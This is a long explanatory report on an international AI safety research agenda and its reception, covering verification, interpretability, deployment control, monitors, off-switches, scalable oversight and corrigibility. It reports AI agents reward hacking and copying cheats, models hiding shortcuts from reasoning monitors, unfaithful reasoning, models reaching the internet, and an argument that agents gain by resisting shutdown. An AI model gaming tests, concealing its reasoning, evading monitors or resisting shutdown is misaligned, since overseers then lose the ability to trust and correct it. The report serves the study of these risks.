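Song and colleagues agree that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how leading systems behave, and that good world models are hard to build. But they say a guarantee can be useful even if it covers only some parts of a system, because it leaves less for people to control. Developers could also build systems out of small verified components, starting with the hardware.

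Researchers could also turn some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. Song and colleagues compare this to a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother. The code would contain only the knowledge that the model could express precisely. This limits what the resulting system can do, which may itself make it safer.

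### Robustness testing and formal proof

Verification begins once there is a system to examine. Robustness testing looks for conditions in which the system fails, including deliberate attacks and rare events. Testers may have access only to a model's inputs or also to its internal parameters, and greater access lets them look for more kinds of weakness.

Song and colleagues also want to know how systems behave in groups. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers might be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars do not behave exactly as people do. Song and colleagues warn that such failures are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, but Vaid (2026) demonstrated them in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*.

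Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they had seen any teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect also carried over to new tasks. On a problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

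These results make it risky to judge a team of agents by testing one alone. If each of five agents independently has a 33% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is about 86%, and the others may then copy it. Vaid used a setting in which cheating was easy and visible to teammates, so the rates will differ elsewhere. But in some experiments he changed only the label on the cheat, which is good evidence that the agents were responding to what they saw.

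Formal proof can rule out failures that testing misses. Song and colleagues say it gives a 100% guarantee if its assumptions hold. No one can yet prove much about how a large model will behave, but researchers can prove things about the software around it, including code that AI writes and the barriers that contain a model. A proof that a barrier blocks all internet connections does not depend on the goals of the model inside.

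Such proofs used to require a lot of expert work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says that language models are making formal software verification feasible on a much larger scale. This could make well-tested barriers easier to build, though people still have to set them up correctly. In three of the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models reached the internet because of a configuration error in another company's test environment. A proof about the software would not have helped unless it also covered the configuration.

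### Interpretability

Studying a model's internal workings could reveal problems that don't show in its answers or written reasoning. For example, researchers might use mechanistic interpretability to identify the internal patterns that correspond to deception, then look for those patterns or change them. Song and colleagues wanted methods that work on large models and find faults better than questioning the model does. They also listed tools that trace a model's behaviour to parts of its input or to examples in its training data, though they considered many of the tools for analysing inputs unreliable.

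Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since made their interpretability research more practical. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to trying to solve particular safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team had mainly sought to fully understand how neural networks work, but now gave more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

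Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people could learn less from reading that reasoning. The company also needed to investigate real misbehaviour, which often meant working out what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. These reasons explain why interpretability has become more urgent, but they don't show that the older aim of full understanding is impossible.

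*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal state into ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of a language model. One turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and the other is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained together to make the recovered numbers as close as possible to the originals. This is harder when the description leaves out important information, so training favors descriptions that include it.

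The method does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that works for them but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but nothing in its answers or reasoning showed this.

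### Deliberately flawed test models

To test whether a tool like this can find a fault, researchers need a model whose faults they already know. Song and colleagues recommend deliberately building models with a known fault, which they call "model organisms" after the mice with induced diseases that medical researchers use to test treatments. For example, a researcher might train a model to behave harmfully only when it sees a particular trigger, then ask colleagues who do not know the trigger to find the problem.

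Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their translation tool on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with the tool investigated the model more successfully than agents using comparison methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Outsiders can build such models too, so they can test a company's safety methods without waiting for a real failure.

A fault that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training, so a method that finds nine out of ten planted faults could do much worse on natural ones. Failure on planted faults is more informative than success, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtle faults if it cannot find a simple planted one. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little research of this kind.

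## Control after deployment in the 2025 agenda

A carefully built and tested system may still misbehave in use, so the last part of the 2025 agenda covers detecting misbehaviour and responding to it. Song and colleagues use "control" in the engineering sense of keeping a system's behaviour close to a desired result despite disturbances.

### Control as a feedback loop

Engineers often control a system with a feedback loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Similarly, a company that runs a chatbot can use software to check each answer against the company's rules, block any that break them and alert staff, who adjust the software if it makes too many mistakes.

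Control after deployment is a feedback loop of monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong. Both must happen fast enough to prevent harm. If an agent can delete a database in five seconds but an alert takes a minute to reach staff, they can only repair the damage.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Song and colleagues draw on a theorem about what a controller needs, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby treats regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome for each combination. Ashby assumes that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the regulator keeps giving the same response. The number of different outcomes then cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

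Suppose there are 16 disturbances and four responses. Each response can produce a particular outcome for only one disturbance, so the four responses together can produce it for at most four. The 16 disturbances therefore lead to at least 16 / 4 = 4 different outcomes. To hold the outcome constant, as a perfect thermostat would, a regulator needs 16 responses. Ashby also writes the law in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. In this example, 4 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves at least 2 bits of variation in the outcome.

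Song and colleagues take Ashby's law of requisite variety to mean that safety guarantees are generally possible only if a control system is at least as complex as the system it controls. This does not follow from the law, because Ashby counts a regulator's responses to disturbances and does not measure the internal complexity of the controlled system.

Even a regulator with few responses can sometimes deal with many disturbances. Ashby extends the law to cases where the same response gives the same outcome for several disturbances. If each response does this for four disturbances, four responses can be enough to hold 16 disturbances to a single outcome. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn say that the popular version, which requires at least as much variety in the controller as in the disturbances, "does not hold in general". They give the example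 of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by increasing or decreasing its random movement.

An operator may also accept several outcomes. If all four outcomes in the example are safe, four responses are enough. An off-switch has only two positions, but it can control a very complex machine if stopping is safe.

The paraphrase is more useful as a warning about supervision that depends on judging each case. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. An operator who approves or refuses one action every ten seconds can judge 360 actions an hour. If her agents attempt 3,600 an hour, she must let nine in ten through unchecked or make the agents wait. Song and colleagues similarly expect people's speed, attention and expertise to limit which systems people can control.

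Ashby contrasts this active defence, which he compares to a fencer's parrying, with passive defences such as a tortoise's shell. Containment, or isolating a risky system, is closer to the shell because a barrier can work without information about what the model is planning. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

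### Monitoring users, outputs and hardware

Companies monitor users to find people who are trying to misuse a system. Song and colleagues want methods with few false alarms, which are hard to achieve when misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a service's million users are planning a crime, and that a monitor detects 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 people who are planning a crime and about 10,000 who are not, so fewer than one in 100 of the flagged users is planning a crime. If the company cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the monitor still detects 90% of the people planning crimes, it flags only about 100 innocent people, and nearly half of the flagged users are planning a crime.

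False alarms do particular harm when they lead a company to ban researchers who are testing its model's safeguards. These researchers send the model the same kinds of requests as criminals do, and they could have told the company about weaknesses.

Output filters check what a model produces before the user sees it. Monitors can also examine a user's request, the model's written reasoning or its internal state, and they can record events or look for unusual patterns instead of blocking anything. More thorough checks usually cost more and slow the system down. Song and colleagues suggest dividing systems into parts that each do one narrow task, so that a monitor can check the messages between them. They note that researchers had done little to test how well this works.

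Hardware-enabled mechanisms are tools built into computer chips. Some would let the owner of a data centre see who is running what, where and at what scale. Others would block or stop a job that fails an authentication check.

Song and colleagues consider engineering the main barrier, because designers have to make the tools efficient and fit them into existing data centres. Measuring the volume of computing also has limits, since a month of work on 10,000 chips could be training a language model or running a climate simulation. A tool that inspects the job closely enough to tell them apart may expose trade secrets.

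### Off-switches and human override

Stopping an AI system can be harder than turning off a machine. It may run on many computers at once, and it may be doing something that cannot stop abruptly. If it is driving a car, for example, another system has to take over and bring the car to a safe halt. Song and colleagues also ask how to isolate a faulty part in an emergency while keeping essential functions running.

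In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central off-switch for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks research jobs that run models and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It is part of the wider safeguards OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The switch works by withholding permission, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of a job that should stop. When that job next requests to run the model, the servers check its permission and refuse. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, arises because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers until it works again, so a fault interrupts research but does not leave models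 running unsupervised.

In the 35 seconds a stop takes, a model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500, and an agent could use some of them to take actions. But the time before the decision to stop may matter more. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff had up to 30 minutes, about 51 times as long as the stop itself, to confirm that an alert was false before the company halted the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. For more serious risks, the monitoring system can pause a job directly.

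OpenAI had reason to improve the link between alerts and shutdowns because an earlier alert had not led to the expected shutdown (Olivier, 2026, *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*). Control Room covers research jobs, including models still in training, while OpenAI's public services have separate shutdown procedures.

Human override lets a person replace a system's decision with a safe one. For example, a bank could let an agent prepare payments but require an employee to approve the large ones. If the bank asks for approval too often, it loses much of the benefit of the agent, and employees may start approving payments without reading them. The Singapore Consensus recommends developing ways to measure how much control people really have over a system, since requiring an employee's approval is only weak evidence of control.

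### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. Reading it can reveal a harmful plan before the model carries it out and help investigators tell a mistake from deliberate cheating. For example, one model was easy to catch because it wrote "let's hack" while looking for flaws in its scoring.

Companies rely heavily on this kind of monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and combined it with classifiers that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, eWeek reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* covered the expense and a weakness that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki acknowledged: a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

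Song and colleagues cite experiments in which models said they had reached an answer by a logical argument when they had actually used a hint they should have ignored, such as the correct option always being B. A monitor that read only the argument would have found nothing wrong.

Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them, which someone reading only the reasoning would miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

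A model can avoid such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a reward, training pushes the model to keep taking it without writing about it. Google therefore does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still penalise the shortcut itself when it shows up in the model's actions.

This was an accident in one training run, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But the result is consistent with the earlier case in Song and colleagues' report, where a model learned to disguise its plans after its developer penalised them. Even a developer that avoids this mistake may find the method less useful over time, because newer models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

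### Scalable oversight

If AI systems become much more capable than people, their overseers may be unable to judge their work even with full access to it. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to make up for this disadvantage. One approach gives the weaker overseer more computing power, and another has two capable systems argue against each other while the overseer judges. Song and colleagues warn that these methods might not work for systems beyond human ability.

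Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the problem. Three of the four authors, including Tegmark, also contributed to the 2025 report. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and they rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

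where *d* is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. With equal ratings the overseer wins 50% of the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind, and 9% if it is 400 points behind.

A model's skill at a particular game also depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that below some level of ability a model cannot play the game properly, so small improvements do not help, and that above that level skill rises in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows. Results from a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding to a total and try to reach 21 first, roughly fit this pattern.

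They then had language models play four games that resemble oversight, and estimated how often overseers would succeed against a model 400 points above them in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret opponent in a group | Both sides, but overseers gain more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge | 51.7% |
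| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | Both sides, but opponents gain more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI system contained | The overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% looks best but is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The Backdoor Code result is also less alarming than it seems, because more capable models did better mainly by producing altered programs that worked more often. Among the programs that worked, overseers found the more capable models' faults no harder to detect.

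The estimates allow for a chain of overseers. People could use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, because every step has to succeed.

Suppose that the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, that each point of ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. If the chain divides the gap evenly, the formula gives these results:

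| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work best here, although the chain still fails two times in three. If the overseer has no advantage in the game, adding steps lowers the success rate, from 1.0% with one step to 0.8% with two. A long chain therefore makes sense only after researchers find kinds of oversight that favour the overseer.

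Oversight may also have to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of models brought an independent 5% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after 14 generations.

These percentages do not predict how often real oversight will fail. Researchers told the models to act as opponents, and a model that describes an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The games also tested one step at a time, whereas real mistakes can carry over from one step to the next. Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like rather than ability. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose applying the same method to more realistic tests. Their work is mainly useful because it lets people who disagree about oversight say which assumption they would change and calculate the effect.

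Leading companies already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, without waiting for better estimates. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues observe that this practice is becoming more common, including in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight.

### Corrigibility

Oversight is of little use if a system resists correction. A corrigible system lets an authorised person change its goals or shut it down. Corrigibility is hard to guarantee for an agent that pursues a goal, because shutdown usually prevents it from achieving that goal.

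Suppose an agent gets 10 units of reward for finishing a task and nothing if someone stops it, and the chance of being stopped is 20%. Its expected reward is 8 units if it leaves that chance alone and 10 if it eliminates it. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent people from stopping it, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

The agent's designers could also give it 10 units for being stopped, which would remove its reason to resist. But with 11 units, the agent would do better by getting itself stopped, and with 9 it would still prefer to continue. The right amount also changes during the task as the agent's prospects improve or worsen. Even with exactly the right amount, the agent has no reason to keep the off-switch working, so it might disable the switch as a side effect of something else.

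Designers could add a rule against interfering with the switch, but they would then have to specify what counts as interference. Song and colleagues also want to know whether an agent that modifies itself, or builds a successor, would remain willing to accept correction. They recommend theoretical work and experiments, since current language models may not behave like ideal agents that maximise a reward.

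Corrigibility has a drawback too, because a system that obeys whoever is in charge also obeys someone who has stolen their credentials. Corrigibility therefore depends on good security and some agreement about who should be in charge. Supporters usually reply that people can still fix a mistake in a corrigible system, while a system that resists correction is safe only if its reasons for resisting are good.

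### Scientist AI

Another way to avoid the problem is to build an overseer that has no goals of its own. Bengio and other researchers proposed a "Scientist AI" of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and answer questions but would not act. One component would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would take uncertainty into account.

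Song and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action violated any plausible interpretation of the safety rules. Suppose an agent is about to delete old files. The guardrail estimates a 0.1% chance that this breaks a rule to stay within the assigned folder and a 4% chance that it breaks a rule against destroying anything people still need. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion because one of the estimates exceeds it.

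This approach puts caution ahead of usefulness, and the balance is hard to get right. Considering more interpretations makes a guardrail less likely to miss the one that matters, but considering too many makes it block almost everything. Small risks also accumulate. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions that each carry a 0.1% risk of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63%. Designers could limit the total risk of a task rather than the risk of each action, but the guardrail would then have to block more actions.

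A more basic objection is that the guardrail may have to understand plans made by a more capable system. Supporters of the guardrail can reply that recognising danger may be easier than devising a plan, and that the guardrail can refuse anything it does not understand. Song and colleagues say that some approaches could be guaranteed to detect unsafe actions within a known margin of error. Like other guarantees, this one would depend on how well the system's theories matched the world.

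The design also cannot prevent someone from turning the Scientist AI into an agent. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and have other software carry out the answers. Its safety would therefore depend partly on who had access to it.

Song and colleagues also call for research on "AI control" protocols, which aim to keep a system safe even if the model inside it works against its safeguards.

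### Monitoring the wider ecosystem

A company can monitor only its own systems, but some risks involve copies, content and agents that move between companies. Song and colleagues call the study of these risks "ecosystem monitoring". It includes collecting data on how people use leading models. This data could reveal new risks early, but collecting it would require ways to protect users' privacy.

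Data provenance means identifying where content came from. Developers can train classifiers to recognise AI-generated material, attach information about its origin or add a watermark. In one kind of text watermark, a secret rule marks about half of the possible next words at each point, and the model chooses marked words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers do not notice, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the marked words.

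In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be marked. The probability that at least 140 would be marked by chance is less than one in 100 million. In a 20-word message, the probability that at least 14 would be marked, the same proportion, is about 6%, which is too high to accuse anyone of using AI. Altering the content can also weaken a watermark. Song and colleagues compare these methods to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

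Model provenance means tracing where a model came from, which matters especially for open-weight models that people copy and modify. A developer can put an identifying pattern in a model's parameters or in its responses to certain inputs. If a harmful model appears online, investigators could then use the pattern to trace the model it came from. Researchers still need to find out whether these patterns survive further training.

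Agent authentication would let a website check the identity of an AI agent. An online shop could find out which company runs an agent and which customer sent it. The shop would then have someone to contact if something went wrong, although authentication would not show that the agent behaves well. Song and colleagues say the main task is to develop and standardise the protocols.

Compute tracking follows the chips needed for advanced AI, including those sold illegally. It can show who might be able to train a powerful model, but not what they will do with it. Tools built into chips could provide more detail, and a register of sales and shipments could cover chips that lack them.

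Logs of what AI systems do would help investigators work out what happened in an incident. Without them, investigators may be unable to tell whether a harmful action was due to the model, its user or a faulty connection to other software. Companies would have to decide how much to keep, since detailed logs can contain private information. In late 2026, governments took up the agenda's idea of sharing records of serious incidents.

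In their one paragraph on societal resilience, Song and colleagues expect some failures to cause a chain of harms across society, so preparing for one kind of accident may not be enough. They ask for research on protecting the economy, public health and information systems from disruption and misuse. They also call for clear coordination among the people who detect an incident, respond to it and repair the damage. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital's computers, for example, staff would need a way to keep treating patients while investigators looked for the cause.

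## May 2025 to April 2026: reception, use and criticism

Singapore hoped that others would act on the agenda. On the web page for Bengio and colleagues' 2025 report, the organisers wrote that it should help policymakers, scientists, industry and the public talk to each other, improve understanding of risk management and "spur international research collaboration". Over the next year, the report received friendly coverage and some citations, but there is much less evidence that it changed what anyone funded or studied.

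### Praise from participants and comment from outsiders

Most of the early praise came from people who had worked on the report. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website, IMDA's officials called it "a significant international milestone". They suggested that governments and developers could use it as a roadmap, countries could use its terms as a common language, and universities could draw on it to build expertise in safety. The officials thought the common language would help the ten members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, but Singapore is the only member with institutions on the 2025 report's list of contributors. The article is the organisers' own account, and a disclaimer says its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's.

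The officials also wrote that the agenda brings "operational clarity" to the OECD's principles on AI, which call for robust, transparent and accountable systems. That description is generous, because many of the agenda's methods did not yet work reliably.

Press coverage relied on the same people. Davies, writing for Euronews, quoted two members of the planning committee and nobody outside the meeting on the report's merits. Xue Lan called the report a "promising sign" of a shared commitment to safer AI. Max Tegmark said the Paris summit had given the false impression that people disagreed about AI safety. He also said companies could share their safety concerns without revealing their "secret sauce", and hoped governments would soon treat AI like biotechnology, where new drugs have to pass trials. The article highlights a remark that rival governments do not want disasters in each other's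 countries. The highlighted quote is credited to Xue but the body of the article attributes it to Tegmark, so a reader could easily mistake it for the view of an adviser to the Chinese government.

Chinese institutions said little in public. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy reported in *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that its fellow Dong Ting had spoken on the risk assessment panel, but it gave no opinion of the agenda. It counted nearly 100 people from more than a dozen countries, whereas the organisers counted more than 100 from 11. In July 2025, Concordia AI, whose founder Brian Tse contributed to the agenda, published a study of AI safety in Singapore. Tse and another contributor, IMDA's Vanessa Wilfred, spoke on the panel at an event to present the study, according to Concordia AI's *AI Governance in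 Singapore*.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, came closer to an independent assessment, although its director, Dan Hendrycks, had contributed to the report. Its newsletter issue *OpenAI Updates Restructure Plan* concluded that the report broke no new technical ground and did not discuss matters such as geopolitical conflict, but showed how rivals could benefit from working together. The lack of novelty is a mild criticism, because the committee had deliberately built the report from earlier agendas.

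The newsletter also says that every government AI safety institute took part in the meeting, including the US institute and its Chinese counterpart. If so, the US government was represented, even though the contributors' affiliations include no federal agency.

The trade press mostly summarised the text. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* described the three areas and noted that the writers had deliberately left out political questions. MLex published a short notice based on Singapore's official statement. The scarcity of published criticism may mean that experts broadly agreed with the agenda, or that few people outside the meeting thought it important enough to argue about.

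### Citations and evidence of use

A citation shows that a writer knew about the agenda, but showing that the agenda had influence would require identifying a grant, experiment or rule that would have been different without it.

The clearest link to research funding is a footnote in *Expert Survey*, where O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) recommend the 2025 report as one of several sources for people deciding which safety research to fund. (Joe O'Brien, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is not the O'Brien who led the data-filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance*.) The footnote does not show that any funder followed the advice. A year later, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still only hoped that the agenda could inform funding. They name no programme in their executive summary that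 had drawn on the first edition.

Singapore's AI safety institute lists Bengio and colleagues' 2025 report among its resources, and its page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* shows that it also works on related problems. The institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents could complete 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. Some agents finished a task correctly but mishandled the data, so a test that checked only the result would have missed the problem. In 2026, the institute also brought together people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to look for data leaks in AI apps. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection in languages other than English.

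Both projects fit the agenda's call for more realistic tests, but Singapore AISI does not credit the agenda in its summaries of them. Singapore was also doing this kind of work before the meeting, as its joint testing report with Japan shows.

The international network of institutes also worked on topics covered by the 2025 report, but this overlap does not show that the report influenced its work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) records that Britain's institute published an account of a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. In February 2026, the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. The 2025 report had called for procedures that different organisations could share. But the account of the joint test came out only ten weeks after the report, and the institutes had probably started planning the test before they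 could read it.

Qiao and colleagues wrote their study for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. They cite the 2025 report once, in a footnote to a general statement that academic work provides reference points for evaluation, regulation and cooperation. By then, the 2026 edition had been out for four months. Two of the three lead authors, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had contributed to the first edition, so the citation does not show that the agenda had reached new readers. It also does not show that China's government had adopted the agenda, because the study states that it represents no country's position.

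Similar wording elsewhere in China is also weak evidence of the agenda's influence. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference of July 2025 reports that Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design. Both ideas also appear in the Singapore agenda, but scientists had already proposed red lines in Beijing more than a year before it came out.

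It is hard to tell whether the 2025 agenda influenced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At least eight of the report's authors, including Bengio, Russell, Casper, Mindermann and Denise Wong of IMDA, had contributed to the agenda and could have brought the same ideas to both works. The agenda had also drawn on the first International AI Safety Report. The only consequence that is easy to document is that the organisers held a second meeting in 2026 and revised the agenda.

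### The missing ranking

According to the page presenting the Singapore Consensus, a key goal of the meeting was "identifying and prioritising" research areas. The report identifies many areas but does not rank them. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about the report and three other overviews of the field, and warn that without a ranking, funders may favour the best-known laboratories and currently popular approaches over more useful work.

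They tried to provide one with a survey. They divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew well. Between December 2024 and March 2025, before the Singapore meeting, 53 people responded, rating an average of about five areas each. Of those who gave their background, about half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for non-profit groups, and one worked for a government.

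Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings "importance" and "tractability" and multiplied them to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. These areas came top:

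| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How new abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
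| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

All five appear in some form in the Singapore agenda, which is unranked. The survey adds a reason to start with them and shows which important work might need a larger budget. For example, controlling access to models and securing their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A funder with $10 million could use that difference when deciding what to support.

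The exact order means little, though. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen to 19.83 and it would have come third. With a 3, it would have come sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because they had too few ratings. They say that their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of them averaged below 4 for tractability. They call the results directional and recommend treating the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

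These problems offer some defence of the Singapore agenda. Any ranking depends on what it measures, and someone mainly concerned about privacy or bias would not define importance by deaths and billions of dollars. The 113 contributors would have had to agree on a definition before voting, and the meeting lasted one day. But there were more than twice as many contributors as survey respondents, and the organisers could have asked them for written ratings. Even an anonymous poll using several definitions of importance would have given readers more information than the word "priorities" in the title.

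### Agreement on contested topics

Choosing topics by consensus, as the organisers did, may favour those that nobody opposes. This objection is an inference from their method and is not taken from a particular critic of the 2025 report. The nearest published comment is the Center for AI Safety's remark that the report broke no new technical ground.

The consensus process did not remove everything controversial from the 2025 report. Bengio and colleagues say they tried to include the topics and terms that researchers from different fields suggested, and the report kept several contested ideas, including chips that can block a computing job and AI systems deliberately designed without autonomy. The process may have made the list longer, because participants had little reason to oppose one more paragraph on a topic they thought useless.

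In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, the five areas on which experts agreed most all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection. They disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms into practice, and three of the ten most disputed areas concerned hardware and infrastructure security. The Singapore Consensus recommends both kinds of research without showing that experts may be much surer about one than the other. However, each area received so few ratings that the survey can only suggest where the real disagreements are.

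### Policy and incentives

The Center for AI Safety and The Decoder both noted that the agenda leaves out political questions, though neither called this a fault. Bengio and colleagues, who also wrote the agenda, were blunter in the 2026 report. They conceded that better methods are not enough "without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms", and added a list of research priorities for each area of policy.

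An analysis of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, by the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) found several obstacles to working with the United States. The analysis was not about the Singapore agenda, but the obstacles were political, and a better way to test models would not remove them. The American institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its future was uncertain. The US administration emphasised AI's opportunities over its dangers, and attitudes in both countries were hawkish. China's leaders had expressed concern about safety, but their immediate priority was to promote innovation for economic growth.

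The Singapore Consensus never presented technical solutions as sufficient, and leaving out policy made it easier for officials and company employees to take part. Technical work can also make later agreements possible. For example, two governments cannot enforce a limit on computing power until they can measure it. These are good reasons to restrict the agenda to technical research, but someone else then has to persuade companies and governments to use the results.

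### Safety research that makes models more capable

Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that some research described as safety work may mainly measure or improve a model's general abilities. They made this argument ten months before the 2025 report came out, so they were not criticising the report.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they combined these into one capability score for each model, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on various safety tests, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. If five models came in the same order except that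 the top two swapped places, the correlation would be 90%.

| Test | What researchers use it to study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resistance to attack | −31.4% |
| Biology questions from WMDP | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

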